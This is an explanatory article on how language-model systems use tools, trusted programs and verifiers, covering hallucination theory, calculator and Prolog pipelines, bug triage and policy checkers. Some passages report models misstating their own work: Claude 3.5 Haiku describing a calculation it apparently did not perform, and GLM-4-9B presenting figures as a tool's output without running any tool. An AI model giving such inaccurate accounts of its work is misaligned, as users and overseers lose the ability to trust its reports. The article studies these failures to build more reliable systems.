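# Tool use and external verifiers in language-model systems: letting programs establish the facts and the model interpret them

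## What it means for a model to comment on facts and not to vouch for them

Language models often state facts that an ordinary program could compute or look up, such as a sum, a count of late orders, or the squares that a chess piece attacks. In a system that uses tools and external verifiers, the program supplies or checks those facts and the model explains them. For example, the chess comment "Qe4 attacks the bishop on b4" means that a queen that has just moved to e4 could capture a bishop on b4. This is true only if the two squares between them, c4 and d4, are empty. The comment sounds right even if they aren't, because e4 and b4 are both on the fourth row and a queen moves along rows.

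*Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses the sentence as an example in its framework for fact-checking chess commentary. In the paper's worked case, a program lists the squares attacked from e4, and b4 is not among them, so the sentence is false.

When a model writes "the queen attacks b4" unaided, it vouches for the claim, because its own output is the only evidence. If its input includes a list of attacked squares, the model can comment on facts from that list by choosing which to mention, connecting them with other facts and explaining why they matter to a player. A model can do both in one paragraph, so the distinction applies to each claim separately. In "the queen attacks b4, so Black will have to retreat", the first claim may be supported by the list, while the second is the model's own inference.

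### Why a fluent sentence is weak evidence

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over text. After the words "Adam Kalai was born on", a well-trained model gives high probability to dates and almost none to vegetables, but the most likely date isn't necessarily correct. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that the model states with confidence. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

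Their explanation starts from an easier task, sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can serve as such a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_sort is the sorter's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, V and E are the sets of valid statements and errors, and δ measures miscalibration, which the paper argues is small after the first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a sorter cannot learn those that are missing from its training text. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and the model must therefore make errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear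 exactly once, we should expect the model to give false answers on at least a fifth of birthdays after the first stage.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right still scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

The paper's invented examples include "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", which it labels valid, and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29", which it labels an error. The two statements have the same grammar and seem equally precise, so a reader could tell which is valid only by checking a register of birthdays.

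A model's account of how it reached an answer is not proof either. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Their method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, so it may have missed the calculation. The addition example avoids this problem because the researchers did find a mechanism. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to approximate the sum and another to determine its last digit, but its explanation described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

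Kalai and colleagues cite work that detects likely errors from a model's internal activations, or from inconsistencies between its answers to related questions. A reader with only one paragraph of output can use neither method, and can find out whether a figure came from a computation only by looking for the computation.

### Tools, trusted programs and verifiers

To back a claim with a computation, a model usually makes a tool call, a structured request to run a program. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". Other software carries out the request, and the result goes back into the model's context (the text it works from). In the example from OpenAI's *Function calling*, a weather function returns a temperature of 25 and the unit C, and the model then writes that it is 25°C in Paris.

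A trusted program is ordinary software whose output the system treats as fact, such as a chess engine, a proof checker or a database. "Trusted" means that the designer has chosen to rely on the software, which may still have bugs. A trusted program can be very small. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time; a line of Python that counts letters returns 1. In *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, Marc Brooker has a model write a letter-counting program like this. He notes that a better model could count the letters itself, but at roughly a million times the cost per example.

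A verifier is a trusted program that accepts or rejects something the model has proposed. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong proposal, and a complete verifier never rejects a right one. For example, the model might propose that a number is prime. A program that accepts only numbers on a stored list of the first thousand primes is sound but incomplete, because it rejects every larger prime. A program that accepts 2 and all odd numbers above 1 is complete but unsound, because it accepts 9. A program that tries every possible divisor is sound and complete, but slow.

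Soundness matters most when the model can try again after each rejection, a loop known as generate-and-test, because each attempt is another chance for the verifier to accept an error. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a second language model as the verifier, rather than a trusted program, and trained it to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They labeled the training solutions by final answer alone, so flawed reasoning that happened to reach the right answer counted as correct. As the verifier chose among more candidate solutions, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the larger pools contained wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

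### From question to answer in four steps

Suppose a manager asks how many orders were late in November. A system that uses a database answers in four steps, and a different kind of error can occur at each step.

1. **Translation.** The model turns the question into a query. "Late" may mean dispatched after the promised date or delivered after it, and a query with the wrong meaning still runs. The error here is an exact answer to a different question.
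2. **Computation.** The database runs the query and returns 212. Errors at this step belong to the program and its data: missing records, a bug, a rounding rule.
3. **Reading the result.** The model interprets what came back. It may take 212 orders for 212 customers, or take an empty result to mean that no order was late when nobody had loaded the November data.
4. **Writing.** The model composes the reply. It may turn 212 into 221, or add that a carrier's strike caused the delays, which no query supports.

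The same path applies to the chess sentence, where querying the board as it stood before the queen moved would be a translation error.

*Fact and Fluency*, a paper from the period of GPT-4, measures how closely a model keeps to the facts it is given. Its system derived facts by database analysis, turned them into plain sentences, and then gave those sentences to a model to write up. The researchers checked 194 of the resulting reports by hand. On average, the supplied facts supported 83.5% of a report's claims and contradicted 2.5%, while 13.8% had no basis in them. Some of these unsupported claims were harmless additions, such as a definition of a statistical term, but a report on wildfires in California ended by claiming that the state's situation was worse than the national average. GPT-4, one of the two models in the study, tended to end its reports with broader context, which often led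 to unsupported claims of this kind.

### How the pattern developed

The idea of establishing facts before putting them into words predates large language models. Karen Kukich's *Design of a Knowledge-Based Report Generator* (1983) described Ana, a system that wrote stock market summaries. A C program first turned half-hourly Dow Jones figures into facts, such as a close of 1083.61, down 0.18. Hand-written rules then drew messages from the facts, such as that the market was "mixed" if the Dow closed up while more shares fell than rose. Two further modules ordered the messages and chose the phrases. Ana could report that Eastman Kodak's shares had advanced, but because its data held no company news, it could neither add that Kodak had announced a new colour film nor make up such news. Neural networks later took over the wording, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) recounts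 that they could produce fluent reports that did not match the underlying records.

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues trained language models to use a calculator while writing out solutions to mathematics problems. Their dataset, GSM8K, contains 8,500 grade-school problems and marks each calculation with special brackets. A model trained on it planned every step in words, but when it wrote a calculation in these brackets, a calculator filled in the result, overriding the text the model would have written.

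Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, went further by having the model write a Python program for each problem and the Python interpreter run it. To measure the benefit, they replaced one number in each GSM8K problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. The share of problems solved by Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, fell from 65.6% to 23.1% when it reasoned in words, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% when it wrote programs. In 16 of 25 cases they inspected, the worded reasoning hardly changed with the larger numbers, so the failure was mainly in the arithmetic.

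The programs still had to be correct. One of the paper's problems lists furniture and vegetables and asks for the number of vegetables. The model writes down which items count, and Python adds them up to 7. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "an interpreter faithfully executes a wrong program", so if the model had left out the two onions, Python would have returned 5 just as reliably.

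In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to looking things up. Their model alternated between written reasoning, requests to a simple Wikipedia tool, and reading the text that came back. They classified by hand 50 right and 50 wrong answers to questions that draw on several articles, and did the same for the model reasoning without the tool. Invented facts or reasoning made up 56% of the failures without the tool and none of the failures with it. Yet the tool did not raise the score, which was 27.4% with it and 29.4% without. Searches that returned nothing useful caused 23% of ReAct's failures, and faulty reasoning caused 47%, against 16% without the tool. The total number of failures barely changed, so the errors had largely moved to other steps. The samples are small and the tool was deliberately weak, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but this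 movement of errors is a general risk.

Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the pattern to chess in *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*. They took the verdict on a move and the better alternative from a chess engine, and listed every attack on the board in the model's input.

The designers of these systems had either decided in advance when the program would run or shown the model worked examples for each task. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to place the calls itself. The model first inserted candidate calls into ordinary text, and software executed them. The researchers kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict by at least a set threshold, then trained the model on the calls they kept. In one of their examples, the model writes that 400 of 1,400 participants passed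 a test, pauses for a calculator to return 0.29, and continues with "29%".

Toolformer also shows that a tool need not be a trusted program. Its calculator rounded everything to two decimal places, so it would have returned a rate of 1 in 400 as zero. Its question-answering tool was another language model, which Toolformer called 98.1% of the time on a test of filling in missing facts. The scores improved, but the answers came from a model that could itself be wrong.

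Tool calls have since become a standard feature of commercial models, and Anthropic and OpenAI both document them as an ordinary part of building an application.

### What the pattern promises

When a trusted program supplies a claim, the claim is as reliable as the program, whatever the model would have guessed. This is a large gain when the program is a calculator and the model is poor at arithmetic. But it covers only the computation, and the model must still translate the question for the program, read the result and write the answer. Suppose the program never fails, and the model translates 95% of questions correctly, reads 99% of those results correctly and then writes 98% of the answers faithfully. Unless errors happen to cancel out, about 92% of the answers will be right, and most of the wrong ones will contain a correctly computed figure.

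The pattern doesn't ensure that the model asked the program the right question or interpreted the answer correctly. If the list of attacked squares had included b4, it would have established that the queen attacked the bishop, but not whether the attack mattered. If a pawn defended the bishop, capturing it would lose the queen for a bishop. A second query can check whether the bishop is defended, but it is harder to see what query would settle whether e4 is a good square for the queen. Hebbar and colleagues hold that computation cannot fully capture plans, coordination and positional ideas, and for those the reader still has to rely on the model's judgment.

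## Deciding which claims a program should settle

A sentence such as "Late orders rose to 212 in November, which is worrying" mixes a count with an opinion, so the system designer first splits the text into single claims. The designer can then ask five questions about each claim, in this order.

1. Does the claim depend on a term that nobody has defined? An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, met such a case in Ryanair's refund policy. The policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours, but leaves unclear whether passengers who flew anyway qualify. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide, and the claim can then go through the other questions.
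2. Does a record already hold the answer? "This order left the warehouse on 3 November" needs only a lookup. The entry may be wrong, but the model has no better source.
3. Can a program compute the answer exactly? This covers sums, counts and the squares that a queen attacks.
4. Can a program check an answer once someone has proposed it? Finding a proof may take years, but a proof checker can go through a finished one line by line.
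5. Can a program give a strong approximation? A chess engine can't search every continuation of a middlegame, but it can examine millions of positions and estimate that White is ahead by the equivalent of a pawn and a half. The written answer should present this as an estimate.

If the answer to all five questions is no, the claim is a matter of judgement. The model can argue that 212 late orders are worrying, or that e4 is a good square for the queen, as long as the wording shows that this is an opinion.

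### When handing a claim over pays

Whether to hand a claim over depends on the first three of the four steps from question to answer. Let t be the probability that the model translates the question correctly, c the probability that the program then returns the right result, and r the probability that the model reads it correctly. If the three are independent, the route through the program succeeds with probability t·c·r. It beats an unaided model of accuracy a when

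t · c · r > a

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.85, c = 0.999 and r = 0.95. If t = 0.97, the product is 0.92 and the program is worth using. If t = 0.85, the product is 0.81 and the model does better alone, even though the program is almost never wrong. The two approaches are equally accurate when t is about 0.90. Because c and r can't exceed 1, using the program can improve accuracy only if the model translates questions more accurately than it answers them. In most systems with a mature program, then, improving the translation will raise accuracy more than improving the program.

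The independence assumption is usually a little pessimistic, because a confusing question may cause both a bad translation and a misreading, and fewer questions fail overall when the failures overlap. It also matters that *a* and *t* are measured on the same kind of question, since a model's average score on a broad benchmark is weak evidence of how well it counts late orders.

The test treats every failure alike, whereas a wrong answer often does more harm than no answer. It also ignores delay, price and engineering effort. A fuller comparison is that the program pays when

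(1 − a) · L > w · L + u · A + k

A program is worth using if it reduces the losses from wrong answers by more than it adds in other costs. Those costs include passing unanswered questions to a person, running the program, delay, and engineering work. Suppose a wrong answer costs $5, the model alone is wrong 15% of the time, and the model with the program answers every question and is wrong 8% of the time. The program then saves 35 cents a question. If running it costs 5 cents a question, the net saving is 30 cents, and $30,000 of engineering work takes 100,000 questions to pay back.

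The same reasoning shows when a system should abstain from answering. If a wrong answer costs $1,000 and referring the question to a person costs $270, the system should answer only when it has at least a 73% chance of being right.

### Domains that a program can only partly compute

The hard cases are claims that a program can compute only in part, because the rest needs interpretation. Claims about access-control policies, the files that determine who may do what in a cloud system, are an example. A program can compute exactly which requests a policy allows, but not whether the administrator meant to allow them.

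Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explained access control policies fluently but could not reason about them precisely enough to be relied on. Their tool first computes a formal description of the requests a policy allows, which a model then simplifies for the reader. The tool then computes how closely the simple version matches the formal one, and shows the formal version instead if the match falls below a threshold set by the user. People still decide whether the policy is the one they want, and in a user study the tool raised their accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest sub-task.

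A designer can draw the same line within a single task. *Forethought* (Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) does this for the task of putting a user's requests in a workable order. A small language model decides which requests depend on which, and ordinary code then sorts them. The sort is correct by construction, but if the model misses a dependency, the code may still put the requests in the wrong order. Bhat and colleagues therefore test the learned steps on examples and reserve the word "guarantee" for the coded ones.

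### Calculating income tax with a logic program

Income tax is partly computable too, because the arithmetic is exact once someone has decided which rules apply to which facts. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) had models make those decisions and left the calculation to Prolog, a programming language that derives answers from stated rules and facts.

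One study used SARA, a dataset with nine sections of the US federal tax code and 376 invented cases. SARA's creators edited the statutes to make them self-contained and unambiguous, and translated every statute and case into Prolog by hand. The study took the 100 cases that ask for an amount of tax and counted an answer as correct only if it matched to the nearest dollar.

In the direct variant, the model read the statutes and the case and calculated the tax itself. In the second variant, it wrote a Prolog program containing both the rules and the facts, and a Prolog engine ran it. If the program failed or took more than ten seconds, the system left the case unanswered. In the last variant, the model received the hand-made Prolog translation of the statutes and five similar cases already in Prolog, so it only had to translate the facts of the new case.

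Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what each system would cost a firm that accepted liability for the system's errors. If the system overstated the tax, the firm paid the excess. If it understated the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the amount due, whichever was larger, the firm paid a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Each unanswered case cost $270, the average American's cost of filing.

| Model | What the model does | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Estimated cost per return |
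|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Calculates the tax | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 ± 493 |
| GPT-4.1 | Translates rules and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 ± 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | Translates facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 ± 342 |
| o3 | Calculates the tax | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 ± 2,638 |
| o3 | Translates rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 ± 22 |
| o3 | Translates facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 ± 59 |
| GPT-5 | Calculates the tax | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 ± 288 |
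| GPT-5 | Translates rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 ± 29 |
| GPT-5 | Translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 ± 10 |

Prolog improved accuracy and lowered cost for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. GPT-5 got 76 cases right when it calculated the tax itself, but only 53 when it had to translate both the rules and the facts into Prolog, so Prolog fails the t·c·r test for GPT-5. However, the wrong answers fell from 24 to 13, and the estimated cost fell from $299 to $123, about $92 of which came from unanswered cases. The margin of error on the $299 is so wide that the saving is likely but not certain.

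Giving GPT-5 the statutes in Prolog raised its number of correct answers to 86, at a cost of $16 per return. The $16 excludes the cost of translating the statutes, though a firm could spread that cost over every return it files.

The number of errors is a poor guide to their cost. With the statutes supplied, GPT-4.1 made eight mistakes and GPT-5 made nine. Excluding unanswered cases, GPT-4.1's mistakes cost roughly $2,900 each and GPT-5's about $25.

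The researchers also tried accepting an answer only if two attempts agreed. When GPT-4.1 had to reach the same figure by direct calculation and by translating the facts, it made no errors but left 53 cases unanswered, and the cost was $143 per return. For GPT-5 with the statutes supplied, requiring two translations to agree removed three errors and added five unanswered cases. This raised the cost from $16 to $29, because referring the five extra cases at $270 each cost more than the three errors had.

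SARA is easier for Prolog than real tax work would be. Every case has a Prolog translation that yields the right answer, and the editors removed the ambiguities that a tax adviser has to resolve. The cost formula also assigns no cost to smaller underpayments. The ranking of the variants differs between models, so a firm would need to repeat the comparison whenever it changed models.

### Ruling out bugs in software

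Static analysis tools examine source code without running it and warn of possible errors, but many of their warnings are false alarms. A single run that triggers the bug is enough to confirm a warning, but dismissing one requires showing that no run can trigger the bug, which a model's explanation can't do, however sensible it sounds.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in an Android sound driver. The code rejects any value above 16, then uses the value to limit a loop that writes to an array of 16 entries. But the value is a 64-bit number that can be negative. The number −(2³² − 17) passes the check, then becomes 17 when the code copies it into a 32-bit variable, so the loop writes past the end of the array. Human reviewers and an earlier filter based on a language model had both missed this bug.

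The system Evident relies on Frama-C/Eva, an analyzer that accounts for every value the inputs could take, to decide whether to dismiss a warning. Eva would take too long on the whole kernel, the core of the operating system, so the model writes a harness, a small C program that sets up just enough of the surroundings for Eva to analyze the suspicious code. Evident dismisses the warning only if Eva rules out the error in the harness.

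The harness is a translation, and it can be wrong. If the model restricts the harness's input to values between 0 and 16, Eva will correctly find the harness safe even though the driver still has the bug. Evident therefore makes the relevant numeric inputs cover the full range of their type. It also checks that the harness doesn't narrow them later, that Eva reaches the suspicious operation, and that the harness doesn't skip a step on the path described in the warning. If the model can't repair a harness that fails these checks, the warning stays on the list.

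Li and colleagues tested Evident on 200 warnings, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 were false alarms. With GPT-5.5, Evident dismissed 102 false alarms and no real bugs. BugLens, an earlier system that lets the model decide which warnings to dismiss, dismissed 127 false alarms and 14 real bugs with the same model. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could search the full kernel source, dismissed 124 false alarms and 18 real bugs. Telling Codex to prioritize not missing bugs reduced the number of real bugs it dismissed from 18 to 11.

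Evident is less accurate than BugLens (71.0% versus 76.5%). It raises 25 more false alarms for people to review but avoids 14 missed bugs, so it is the better choice if missing a bug is more than about 1.8 times as bad as reviewing a false alarm. That is surely the case for security flaws in a phone's operating system.

In one variant of Evident, GPT-5.5 chose the input values itself and nothing checked its harnesses. The system dismissed nine real bugs. In another variant, GPT-5.5 saw Eva's results from Evident's harnesses but could overrule the analyzer. Even with those results, it dismissed four real bugs, and in three of those cases it had reasoned wrongly about how C handles integers.

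Zero misses out of 40 is encouraging, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. All but one of the real bugs came from the same detector. The researchers had also debugged their checks on the same 200 warnings, although with harnesses from a different model. Each warning took about ten minutes and $0.50 of model use. That is acceptable for a code review, which can run overnight, but 98 of the 200 warnings still needed a person.

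### Checking answers against a company's policy

Amazon Web Services sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that tests a chatbot's answers against a written policy. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules, which the customer can inspect and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. If the translations agree, a program called a solver determines whether the conclusion must be true, must be false or could be either, given the rules and premises.

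An and colleagues give the example of a park's admission fees. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that it isn't. Low-season admission costs $37.50. The senior discount takes off 40%, a processing fee adds $10, and 10% tax brings the total to $35.75, which is more than the senior has. The park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Using them caps the discount at 25%, but buying $15 of credit for $9 reduces the total to $35.34, which the senior can afford. The solver found both scenarios and reported that the chatbot's answer didn't follow from the policy. Two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, had accepted that answer.

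AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in its launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The published evidence supports a narrower claim. An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, report 99.4% "soundness", which they define as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. The service accepted 10 of 558 wrong proposals, so it is not a sound verifier in the usual sense.

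The service also approved only 169 of 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42.4%. A panel of three language-model judges without a solver approved 366 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. The service approved a third as many wrong answers as the panel, but also fewer than half as many correct ones. That trade-off is reasonable if a wrong approval could lead to a lawsuit and staff can handle the answers the service doesn't approve, but not for a chatbot that has to answer most questions itself.

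Those results come from policies that no person had corrected. For the Ryanair policy, several hours of human correction raised the share of correct answers that the checker approved from 25% to 45.5% and removed both of its wrong approvals. The test had only 62 items, and about a third were held out from the corrections. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces tools to reduce this manual work.

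A model can use the solver's feedback to revise rejected answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The same checker judged the revised answers, so the share that were actually correct may differ from 46%.

The checker's approval also covers only what the rules can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims that a fake doctor's note allows them to submit homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the checker may approve the claim. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and AWS charges for it even when the translations disagree and the checker reaches no verdict.

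### When to leave the program out

A program adds nothing to a pure matter of judgement, and it does harm when the model translates questions for the program less reliably than it answers them directly. It may also be wasteful for claims that the model already gets right. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark around three reasons for needing a tool: the numbers are too large, the model lacks the fact, or the procedure has too many steps to follow reliably. Each has easy and hard versions, such as 235 × 48 and a multiplication in the trillions.

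Models often called tools even when they didn't need them. On 750 easy tasks, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, made 1,482 calls. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. Qwen3-4B, a small model, lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call saved per task.

A simple classifier did better by predicting from a model's internal activations whether the model would need a tool. The system then started the reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models generally don't have. They can instead decide in advance which kinds of claim always go to a program.

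Unnecessary tool calls may also make answers worse. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) divided GSM8K's grade-school math problems into easy and hard ones, counting a problem as easy if a model solved it without tools in at least half of eight attempts. When they offered tools to six commercial models, average accuracy rose from 16% to 46% on the hard problems but fell from 93% to 86% on the easy ones. They attribute the fall to clutter that the tool calls add to the model's context.

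Part of the drop in scores probably comes from how the problems were chosen. A model that solved a problem by luck in the first round would tend to do worse in the second, with or without tools. One of the six models, GLM-4.6, lost five points on easy problems while making only 0.09 calls per problem. The calls could explain this loss only if more than half of them had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The evidence that these calls are wasteful is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do harm. Offering a tool also does not ensure that the model uses it. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), GLM-4-9B gave plausible figures in the style of a tool's output without having run a tool.

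Extra steps that use only language models need the same scrutiny. Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, compared single model calls with three multi-step set-ups: revising a draft after feedback, choosing the best of three attempts, and debate between two copies of a model. They tested five open models on programming, chess puzzles and mathematics. Averaged over the models, the largest gain on any benchmark was 4.6 percentage points, with roughly two to four times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). No set-up reliably improved results on the chess puzzles, and the gains were no larger on harder problems.

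In the study, choosing the best of three attempts at the programming problems raised GLM 4.7 Flash's score by 18 points but lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 4, so the benefit depends heavily on the model. The study didn't include trusted programs, which can supply facts that another call to the same model can't.

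## Placing the program before, during or after the model's writing

After deciding which claims a program should handle, a designer chooses when the program runs. It can compute facts before the model writes, respond to the model's requests during writing, test each draft until one passes, or check the finished text. The timing determines who picks the facts to compute and which errors can still reach the reader.

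| Arrangement | Who chooses what to compute | What holds if the program is correct | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then narrate | The designer, in advance | Every computed fact in the model's input is true | The reader needs a fact that nobody computed, and the model makes one up |
| Tool calls during writing | The model | Every result correctly answers the query that the model sent | The model sends the wrong query, or none |
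| Generate-and-test | The designer, who writes the tests | Every accepted answer passes every test | The attempts run out, or the tests miss an error |
| Audit of the finished text | The designer, who states what the text must establish | The claims taken from the text pass the check | The extraction loses or distorts a claim |

### Computing the facts first

For a monthly report on late orders, the designer writes a fixed set of queries: how many orders were late, how that compares with last month, and which carriers were slowest. Before the model writes, software runs the queries and puts the results in the model's input. The model then turns them into prose. Kukich's Ana worked this way, with hand-written rules in place of the model, and so did the chess system that listed every attack on the board.

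A person translates each question into a query once and can test the query before anyone relies on the report. The t in the formula t·c·r is then close to 1, and most of the remaining errors come from reading the results and writing them up.

When the program runs first, its fixed list of queries may not cover what a reader wants to know. If the queries count late orders only for the whole company and a manager asks about Denver, the model's input won't include that figure. The model should say so, but it may instead add a claim of its own, as the models in *Fact and Fluency* sometimes did. Computing first therefore suits reports that answer the same questions every time.

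### Letting the model call the program as it writes

With tool calls, the model writes until it needs a fact, requests it, reads the result and continues writing. It can base each query on the previous result. If Denver has the most late orders, the model can look up which carrier serves Denver. But the model also decides whether to run a query at all.

de Mijolla, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Language hooks*, took this decision away from the model. After each sentence, a classifier judges whether a calculator would help. If so, a second language model extracts the calculations from the sentence, and SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, works them out. If SymPy finds an error, the software corrects it and removes any reasoning that follows, and the model continues from there.

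They used GPT-3.5 to compare this with ReAct, in which the model makes the calls, on 500 school math problems from GSM8K. The model scored 79.8% without tools, 74.6% with ReAct and 80.0% with the hook. On a version with much larger numbers, the hook raised the score from 44.2% to 52.2%, while ReAct scored 43.4%. The researchers suspect that ReAct's rigid format, which differs sharply from ordinary text, distracted the model. On questions that needed an encyclopedia, about half of ReAct's failures occurred because the model got stuck repeating steps.

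The hook covers only the calculations that the classifier flags and the second model extracts. It can correct 48 × 12 = 566, but it can't detect that the problem called for division. PAL, which has the model write a whole program, scored 55.8% on the large numbers, slightly more than the hook.

### Generate-and-test

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a general form of generate-and-test. They call each test a critic. Hard critics are programs that test requirements a plan must meet, such as a budget. Soft critics judge matters of style, and can themselves be language models. The loop runs as follows:

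1. The model proposes a plan.
2. A converter, often another call to the model, puts the plan into the format that each critic needs.
3. Every critic tests the plan and returns either an approval or an objection.
4. If all the hard critics approve, the system returns the plan and stops.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the loop goes back to step 1.
6. If the budget of attempts runs out first, the system reports that it found no plan.

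The objections can be as short as "try again", or they can list one fault or every fault. Some critics can also suggest a repair.

If the hard critics are sound, any plan the loop returns is correct, however poor the model is. Whether the loop finds a plan depends on the model, because the critics can only choose among its proposals. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, using a plan checker called VAL raised performance to 82% within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, performance reached only about 10%. VAL worked equally well in both versions, but the model rarely proposed a workable plan when the names were disguised.

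Kambhampati and colleagues concede that when a conventional planning program can solve a problem, using it may take orders of magnitude less computation than a loop in which a model proposes solutions and a program checks them. The loop is more useful for problems whose solutions are easy to check but that no existing program can solve as stated.

For example, *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) used 180 travel-planning requests, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with $1,400. Critics checked each plan's format, hard constraints such as cost and room type, and common-sense constraints such as not repeating a restaurant. With up to ten rounds, the share of plans that met every constraint rose from 4.4% to 20.6% for GPT-4-Turbo and from 0% to 5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 2.8% with only the common-sense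 critics and 1.6% with only the hard-constraint critics.

Those models date from before mid-2024, so the scores are out of date. The critics were the benchmark's own scoring rules, so any plan that satisfied them all automatically counted as a success. The 20.6% measures how often GPT-4-Turbo found such a plan in ten rounds. The system still delivered a plan for all 180 requests, and about 143 of those plans broke at least one rule. A system that followed step 6 would have withheld them.

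### Why the verifier should not be the same model

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, you can check that no two neighboring countries on a map share a color by looking at each border once. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the view that language models also judge solutions more reliably than they produce them. If so, a model could check its own answers, and nobody would need to write a program to do it.

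In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, partly because the wrong options also looked relevant and the request for a review encouraged it to change its answer.

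Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains came from using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When they did the same, GPT-4's score on GSM8K rose to 97.5%, because it could no longer change a right answer into a wrong one. Having copies of GPT-3.5 debate didn't help much. With nine responses per problem, debate scored 83.0%, while taking the most common of nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

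*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compares GPT-4's checking of its own answers with checking by sound programs. The comparison used 100 problems from each of four domains: Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24; graph coloring, where linked points must have different colors; Blocksworld; and a disguised version of Blocksworld.

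| Problems solved (%) | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier only says "wrong" | Sound verifier names the first error | 15 fresh attempts, sound verifier | 25 fresh attempts, sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

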